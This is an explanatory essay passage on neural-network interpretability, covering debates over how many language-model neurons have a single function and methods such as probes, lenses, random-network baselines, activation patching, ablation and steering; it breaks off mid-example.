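He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only about 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls these audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis.

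A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In recent transformers, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the stream $x$:

$$a=\operatorname{SiLU}(g)\cdot u,\qquad g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x,\quad u=w_{\text{up}}\cdot x,\quad \operatorname{SiLU}(g)=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

The neuron adds $a$ times its output vector to the stream, so a negative activation subtracts the vector. With $g=3$ and $u=2$ the activation is about 5.7, and with $u=-2$ it is about −5.7. The two cases can occur on quite different texts. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) separates all four combinations of the signs of $g$ and $u$, because a positive activation can also come from two negative numbers. That activation is usually weak. For example, $g=-3$ and $u=-2$ give only 0.28.

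Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may occur elsewhere. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. She also cites a recent parameter decomposition that found fewer working pieces in a model's MLPs than the MLPs have neurons, though one might expect it to find more if each neuron held many unrelated features.

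### Why the percentage can go from 1.7 to 90

In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The fifty-fold difference between the two figures doesn't measure improvement, because they come from different models and different tests, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles.

The OpenAI team had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in a GPT-2 model, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations token by token. A neuron passed if the predictions matched the real activations closely enough. The 1.7% came from a test that included the passages on which the neuron was most active. When the same neurons and descriptions were tested only on randomly chosen passages, about 0.2% passed. Cammarata's figure depends on judging whether a pole has one main function, which is a different and probably easier standard.

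The number of jobs a neuron seems to have depends heavily on whether weak activations are included. Cammarata describes a neuron that fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on stories of other voyages or on steam engines. Someone who reads only the strongest activations will see one job, while someone who includes the weak ones may count several. People can also disagree about what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count once or twice.

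Better tools also raise the figure. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that scored about as well as a human expert's. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts a neuron's strong activations into separate meanings before describing them, which gives more accurate descriptions than a single pass. A neuron that fails a test allowing one description could therefore pass a test allowing three. Tools can also report too many functions for a neuron. One of Goodfire's tools reported that the Titanic neuron had unrelated functions because it examined only the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

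Cammarata puts little weight on the exact number and cares more about why different things share a neuron. That is a fair position, but the 90% figure has drawn most of the attention, and it doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour the neurons' main functions account for.

### Measuring what the neurons do

Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), partly answers that. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

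They first asked how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the loss had started at 2.0, for example, a 2.9% rise would mean the model gave the correct next token about 6% less probability on average.

Next they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these connections into modes, meaning distinct roles. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.

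Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the description to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Remove the neuron, then restore activations predicted from its description | Repairs 73% of the damage that the team considered repairable |
| Write new text to make the neuron fire | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

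The last two results are more impressive than the first. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as vague as "American politics" would rule out most of it. The second test requires the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and it measures the effect on the model. But the team ran it on strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe, and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

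All the sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

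| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The follow-up also makes Goodfire's own model look less sparse. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert that processes every token untouched. When that expert's neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. With a more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, 12% is enough.

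In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not apply there.

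### What a neuron writes

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. They read its output vector with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens relies on the average effect that small changes in those layers have later in the model.

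One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is a clear example of a polysemantic neuron, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". The automatic description of when it fires, generated by a tool like Choi and colleagues', doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers, which answers the worry that each layer might use its own code. Making the model get a fact wrong, however, usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

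Their 1% doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can write one concept and still fire for several reasons. But the two results are compatible, and it helps that one comes from outside Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

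### Describing a neuron and explaining a behaviour

Several prominent researchers weren't persuaded by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons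 matter is still an open question.

All three spoke before Goodfire published its technical results, which are stronger evidence than a hunch. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't directly contradict each other, because someone could accurately describe nearly every neuron in a model and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

An explanation of the Impressionists prompt has to cover which neurons favour "has", what drives them, and how their effects combine with those of the attention heads. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that neurons can be used as the parts in this kind of explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons need about as few parts as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, and that roughly 100 neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement. They also repeated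 a study by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model is given a city and has to name the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons handled steps such as finding the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

A single behaviour involves far fewer neurons than predicting all text (100 rather than 286,000), but 100 descriptions are still a lot to combine. If each description had an independent 5% chance of being wrong about its neuron on a given prompt, all 100 would be right on only about 0.6% of prompts. Real errors aren't independent and many would be harmless, but someone has to find out which ones are harmless.

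The descriptions also depend on the text used to produce them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares Goodfire's results with the original aims of the field, which included explaining unexpected behaviour and anticipating it in new situations. Suppose a neuron's description is "fires before a verb with a singular subject", but the neuron really responds to whether the first noun is singular. The description would still score well on most English sentences. The error would show up only if someone thought to include prompts such as "Inside the museums the report", where the first noun is plural but the subject is singular.

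## Reading activations and checking that the pattern is real

A description such as "fires before a verb with a singular subject" starts as an observation. Researchers run the model on text, record its activations and notice a pattern, without changing anything inside the network. This takes little work and leads to most of the hypotheses they go on to test. But they can also find patterns that the model never uses, and even patterns in untrained networks.

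### The inputs that most excite a unit

The simplest technique is to run the model on a large body of text, record the activation of one neuron or feature on every token, and read the twenty or so passages where the activation is highest. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected neurons by hand in the mid-2010s found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

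The top passages show what activates the neuron most strongly in that text, but they may be a poor guide to its usual activity. Suppose that in every million tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens and an activation of 1 on another 10,000. The top twenty passages will all come from the 100 strong activations. But the strong activations add up to 1,000 and the weak ones to 10,000, so most of what the neuron writes to the residual stream comes from passages outside the top twenty.

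The pattern a neuron seems to respond to can also depend on the choice of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the sentences that most strongly activated the same neurons in four collections of text, which included Wikipedia, books and Quora questions. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another could have a different theme that looked just as clear. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion, so studying directions instead of individual neurons doesn't avoid it.

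Any collection of text covers only a narrow part of what people write. A neuron might have an activation of 5 on recipes, 4 on song titles and 3 on dates. It would look like a recipe detector on a cooking forum and a song-title detector in a music magazine. Each label correctly describes what activates the neuron most in that collection, but it would be a mistake to assume the label holds for other text.

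### Attention patterns

For each attention head, the weights $a_{ij}$ show how much position $i$ reads from each earlier position $j$. On the prompt "A report about the Impressionists", a researcher might find that a head at "Impressionists" puts 90% of its weight on "report". This shows where the head reads on this prompt, but not what information it copies, which depends on the matrix $W_{OV}$, or whether any later layer uses that information.

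A large attention weight doesn't always mean a large effect, because the head multiplies each weight by the vector it copies from that position. If it puts a weight of 0.9 on a position whose copied vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a position whose vector has length 5, the contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the position with less attention contributes more. A position can also hold information about other words. By the middle layers, earlier heads have moved information between positions, so a head that reads from "Impressionists" may be collecting something about "report".

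Plots of attention became popular soon after transformers did, and researchers have argued ever since about whether the plots explain a model's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns can often mislead, and that attention heads, like neurons, can respond to several unrelated things.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To find out whether a layer carries the number of the subject, a researcher collects that layer's activations $x$ on a few thousand sentences and labels each sentence singular or plural. The probe is a small classifier, often of the form

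$$p(\text{singular})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences not used in training. Such studies were common between 2016 and 2019 and found that activations carry a great deal of information, from parts of speech to sentence length.

High accuracy shows that a simple formula can recover the property from the activations, at least on sentences like those in the test, but the model may never use that property. Suppose a layer's activations are just two numbers, $x=(s,t)$, where $s$ records whether the subject is singular and $t$ records whether the sentence mentions a museum. If later layers read only $s$, changing $t$ has no effect on the output, yet a probe with $w=(0,1)$ recovers $t$ perfectly. Probes on real networks can recover many such unused properties, because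 the residual stream can carry a word's identity through many layers, and that identity determines the word's other properties. For example, a probe might learn that "Impressionists" has 14 letters, which doesn't help the model choose between "has" and "have".

A probe can also pick up the wrong property, such as whether the first noun is singular or plural instead of whether the subject is, if the two match in every training sentence.

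A further problem is that a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. Suppose the task is to label each word's part of speech. A probe that can identify the word from its activations could simply memorise that "report" is usually a noun, even if the network represents nothing about grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Every "report" might get label 7 and every "museums" label 3. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. They then defined

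$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Some made-up numbers show why this helps:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| Large neural network | 94% | 90% | 4 points |

The large probe is more accurate, but it does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 94% is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. The linear probe's 92% is better evidence. The choice can change a study's conclusion. In the language model ELMo, Hewitt and Liang found that probes recovered parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but were much more selective on the second.

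Even a highly selective probe for a property doesn't show that the model uses that property. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Reading intermediate layers as words

Each probe needs its own labelled dataset, and a researcher has to think of the property first. Lenses avoid both requirements by translating activations into the model's vocabulary. The logit lens takes the residual stream after some intermediate layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it were the final one:

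$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\operatorname{norm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\right).$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary. If "has" ranks first at layer 20 of 30, the stream already points towards that answer at that layer. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end, which is roughly true for late layers but often false for early ones.

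Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. It records how much each coordinate of the final stream changes when someone slightly raises each coordinate of an earlier one. Suppose that raising a coordinate in a middle layer by 0.01 raises a coordinate in the last layer by 0.02 in one context and by 0.04 in another. The slopes are 2 and 4, and the lens uses their average, 3. In full,

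$$(J_\ell)_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t',\,j}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t,\,i}}\right],\qquad \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\operatorname{norm}(x^{\ell}J_\ell)\,W_U\right).$$

The average runs over about a thousand stretches of ordinary text, positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The lens therefore reflects words the model might produce later as well as the next one. Averaging also separates a general tendency to say a word from the use of the corresponding concept in one prompt. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

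The J-lens is most useful for steps that a model doesn't write down. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts a version of the lens, gives the example of the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Reaching the answer, eight, normally involves thinking of a spider. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the unstated step was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The J-lens ranked "color" first in early-middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but gave meaningless fragments such as "vah" in earlier layers.

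They also compared the J-lens with the tuned lens, an older method that trains a map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. On the same prompt, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network and mostly skipped Mars. Neel Nanda explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's request. A map fitted to predictions learns whatever usually follows from the current activations, including conclusions the model has yet to compute. The J-lens uses a slope, which measures the effect of a change too small to set off that later computation.

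On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered those steps more reliably than the two methods it was compared with. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but it isn't designed for that.

A word near the top of a J-lens readout means that the activation tends, on average across contexts, to make the model more likely to say that word now or later. The word may not be part of the current computation, and the model can use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage set in the past, it correctly used the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word did appear when they asked when the events took place. The lens also has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens, such as "prompt injection". A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't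 show how the three are related. Readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and some later ones make no sense.

Nanda replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. The lens can help find a model's variables but reveals little about how the model computes them.

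Ayonrinde and Lindsey have since refined the J-lens into the J++ lens. The original gives every position in the text equal weight, although some contribute very noisy slopes. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the groups using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard groups with poor readouts. It also calculates the slopes differently and filters out some spurious words. In preliminary tests, it recovered intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens. But a cleaner readout is also easier to believe, so the lens needs testing on prompts that were not used to choose its weights and filters.

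### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores for sparse autoencoders depend on the underlying model having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual streams of the ordinary models and of several random versions. One version replaced every weight with random noise that matched the mean and variance of the original weight matrix. Another kept only the trained embeddings and unembeddings, and a third used the models' weights from before training began.

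As a control, the researchers gave each word in the trained model a new random embedding every time it appeared. This destroyed any consistent link between words and activations.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A large language model read passages that activated a feature, described the feature, and then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were the ones that activated it. For the largest model they tested, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained version.

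One possible explanation is that text already has the structure that autoencoders look for. Only a few of the many possible words and topics appear in any one passage. Suppose the input to a layer is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly zero feature values and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder can find them after the random layer much as it could before. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions to their inputs, but in toy experiments a small random network with such functions preserved this structure too, and may even have strengthened it.

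A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. But the result doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. If a feature in a random network fires on the word "short", describing it that way is correct, but the description only captures a property of the text that the network has passed along.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not show when they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. In trained models, features in later layers were spread over more tokens, while most features in random models still responded to only one or a few. Spread is only a rough measure of how abstract a feature is, but this result would be expected if training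 builds more complex features layer by layer. Earlier work on chess found a clearer gap, with autoencoders recovering far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested each of the thousands of small volumes, called voxels, that make up a brain scan, but it did not correct for the number of tests. If there are 10,000 voxels and noise passes the test once in a thousand times, about ten voxels will pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this experiment to argue that interpretability needs better statistics.

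In a similar demonstration in the paper, the researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual test of significance. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove them, as it did for the salmon.

A comparison with random networks catches errors that this correction misses. On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment well above chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network's activations can still carry information about which words a sentence contains, so a probe can learn that "awful" usually means a bad review. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on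 the random copies.

The test counts how many of $B$ random networks match or beat the trained one:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number that match or beat it}}{B+1}.$$

If two out of 100 do so, $p=3/101$, or about 0.03.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against stated alternatives. It describes checking that an explanation fits the trained network better than a random one as a weak test, because several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well.

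One reasonable objection to the comparison is that a random network transforms its input, whereas a dead salmon does nothing with a photograph, so finding structure in the network isn't always a mistake. Failing to beat the random copies also doesn't prove that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. Its advantage over them grew in later layers, and a different method might detect what this probe could not. One could also object that each failure is specific to one method and that better methods will fix it, but the paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as weaker probes and random baselines, are statistical controls. It exempts exploratory work from its demands because a hypothesis doesn't need a significance test until someone claims it is true.

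### Controls to run before believing a pattern

Most of the controls are cheap compared with training a model. A researcher who thinks that a neuron or a probe has picked out singular subjects could try these:

- Untrained network: repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test, because if none matches the trained network, $p=1/21$, or about 0.048.
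- Shuffled labels: assign the labels "singular" and "plural" to sentences at random and retrain the probe. Its accuracy on held-out sentences should fall to chance. If it doesn't, some of the test sentences have probably found their way into the training data. When the researcher has picked the best of many layers, repeating that search with shuffled labels shows how good the best layer can look by luck.
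- Random directions: show people the top passages for the neuron and for random combinations of neurons in the same layer, without telling them which is which. If they find equally clear themes in both, the neuron's theme is no reason to single it out.
- Fresh data: use a different collection of text, and add sentences that separate the proposed property from its likely substitutes, such as "Inside the museums the report".
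- Weak as well as strong activations: read passages from across the neuron's whole range, including some with singular subjects where it stays silent.

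## Changing activations to test cause and effect

A probe can show that a layer encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, but not that later layers use this information. The standard test for this is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes.

### One patch, step by step

Take two prompts that differ in one word. "The report about the Impressionists" is the clean prompt, which the model should continue with "has". "The reports about the Impressionists" is the corrupted prompt, which calls for "have". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

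1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the value saved in step 1. Later layers then compute from the replaced value.

The researcher also needs an output measure. A common one is the logit difference $L$, here the logit for "has" minus the logit for "have". The share of the clean behaviour that the patch restores is

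$$\text{recovery}=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $L$ is 3.0 on the clean run, −1.0 on the corrupted run and 2.0 on the patched run, recovery is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4, or 75%. A patch that leaves $L$ at −1.0 scores 0%, and one that lowers it further scores below zero.

Researchers usually repeat this for every head and MLP. The scores needn't add up to 100%. If a head in layer 3 affects the output only through a head in layer 10, copying the saved output of either one could restore the same 75%, because the layer 10 head's saved output includes the effect of the clean layer 3 head.

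A patch tests only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above need a verb next, so patching between them would miss a component that detects the need for a verb. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "The Colosseum is in". Swapping activations with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while using an Italian translation instead shows where it handles the language.

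The Impressionists pair also can't show whether a head tracks the subject or the first noun. Researchers could test this with "Inside the museums the report" and "Inside the museums the reports", where only the subject changes, so a head that tracks only the first noun would copy the same information from both.

The output measure also affects the result. Suppose a component always adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference starts at −1, the probability of "has" rises from 27% to 73%, counting only the two verbs. If the difference starts at 4, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%, and the component looks unimportant. Both guides recommend the logit difference for this kind of search. But a patch that just damages the model until the two verbs are equally likely moves $L$ from −1.0 to 0, which counts as 25% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking the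 logits of the individual answers.

### What to put in the activation's place

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of restoring it. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and overwrites the component's activation with something uninformative. Suppose an activation is 8 when the subject is singular and 12 when it is plural, and the two are equally common:

| Method | Value inserted | Drawback |
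|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The model never produces this value |
| Mean ablation | 10 | The model never produces this value either, though it is closer |
| Resampling | 8 or 12, taken from another input | The result depends on the draw, so it needs averaging |

According to the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, zero ablation in particular is likely to push a model into unfamiliar states. Resampling avoids giving the component an impossible value, but the value it inserts may not fit the rest of the run.

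Zero and mean ablation also remove all the information a component carries, so a drop in performance doesn't show which information the model needed. It might have been the subject's number, the language of the text or something else. Copying activations from a matched prompt changes only what differs between the prompts, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it in most situations.

Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise made a group of MLP layers look two to five times as important as word swaps did. They also studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small correctly completes with "Mary". Under noise, one head that earlier work had found helpful appeared harmful on some measures. They suspect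 that noise breaks the mechanism under study.

Zhang and Nanda also found that searching one head at a time can miss important heads. GPT-2 Small has three main heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, but they detected at most one of these, whether they used noise or word swaps and whether they measured probability or logit difference.

### When two heads can each do the job

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. This tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results for the same component.

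Suppose heads A and B both detect a singular subject. In one network either head is enough to make $L$ equal 3.0, while in another the model needs both. Without enough heads, $L$ is −1.0. Patching head A alone gives:

| Patch | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | $L=3.0$: A is sufficient | $L=-1.0$: A is not sufficient |
| Corrupted A into the clean run | $L=3.0$: A is not necessary | $L=-1.0$: A is necessary |

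A researcher who only removes heads one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the first network, and one who only restores heads one at a time would conclude the same about the second. Removing A and B together would reveal the redundancy in the first network, but the researcher would have to think of testing that pair. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

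"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's activation brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron is sufficient only because its saved activation already contains the results of the earlier steps. In the clean run, the head and both words are necessary too.

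### Following one connection, and estimating many

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Suppose head A comes before head B, and patching either one changes the verb. A might affect the output only through B, or directly, with B amplifying the effect. Path patching can distinguish these cases by letting the change reach only one target. The researcher replaces A's output in the sum that the unembedding matrix reads, but leaves B's input and output as they were. The logits change if A has a direct effect and stay the same if A works only through B.

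Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from slopes. *Conversations* (2025), a paper on steering language models, gives the calculation. For a component with activation $a$ and an output measure $L$,

$$\text{estimated effect}=(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

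One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every component. The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the corrupted and clean values. Suppose $L$ contains the term $\max(0,a-1)$, and $a$ is 0 on the corrupted run and 3 on the clean run. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Attribution patching is useful for choosing which components to test with actual patching, but it can miss one that matters.

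### Steering

Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction without copying them from a particular run. One recipe averages the activations over many prompts with singular subjects and over many with plural subjects, then adds a multiple of the difference:

$$h'=h+\alpha(\mu_{\text{singular}}-\mu_{\text{plural}}).$$

With the averages of 8 and 12 from the ablation example, $\alpha=1$ moves an activation of 12 to 8, a value the model produces. With $\alpha=5$ it becomes −8, far outside the normal range. Experimenters use large values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

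Successful steering shows that a direction can control the output at the strength tested, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about refusal. An experimenter who makes a model refuse by changing its activations has shown that the change affects refusal on the tested prompts. The experimenter would need more evidence to call the direction "the refusal mechanism" or to expect it to work on new kinds of attack. A probe can also read a property accurately from a direction that fails to steer the model reliably.

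### Compensation by later layers

Even a clean ablation can give a misleadingly small effect, because later parts of the network may compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond.

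For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal could also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the same answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. At that rate, removing a layer that directly contributed 2.0 logits would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.6.

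This model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes such compensation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training sometimes breaks components and so rewards networks that can compensate, but they haven't tested this.

A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. Researchers can check for compensation by measuring the direct contributions of later layers before and after the ablation. Holding those layers at their original values would prevent compensation, but it would also hide any effect the component normally has through them. It makes sense to report results both with and without the later layers held fixed.

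### Activations the model never produces

Copying values from one real activation into another doesn't guarantee a realistic result. Grant and colleagues show this with a geometric example. Suppose that all normal activations for some class lie within distance 1 of (0, 0), and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from (0, 0) and so outside the normal region. They also found that three methods researchers use on real models produce activations that differ from normal ones: adding average differences, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching learned directions.

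A departure from normal activations is harmless if the next weight matrix multiplies the unusual part by zero, because nothing downstream changes. But some departures activate a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. The patched model may then misleadingly give exactly the answer the researcher predicted, for a reason unrelated to how it normally works.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and returns $x$:

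$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x.$$

The first hidden value varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, an experimenter replaces only the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

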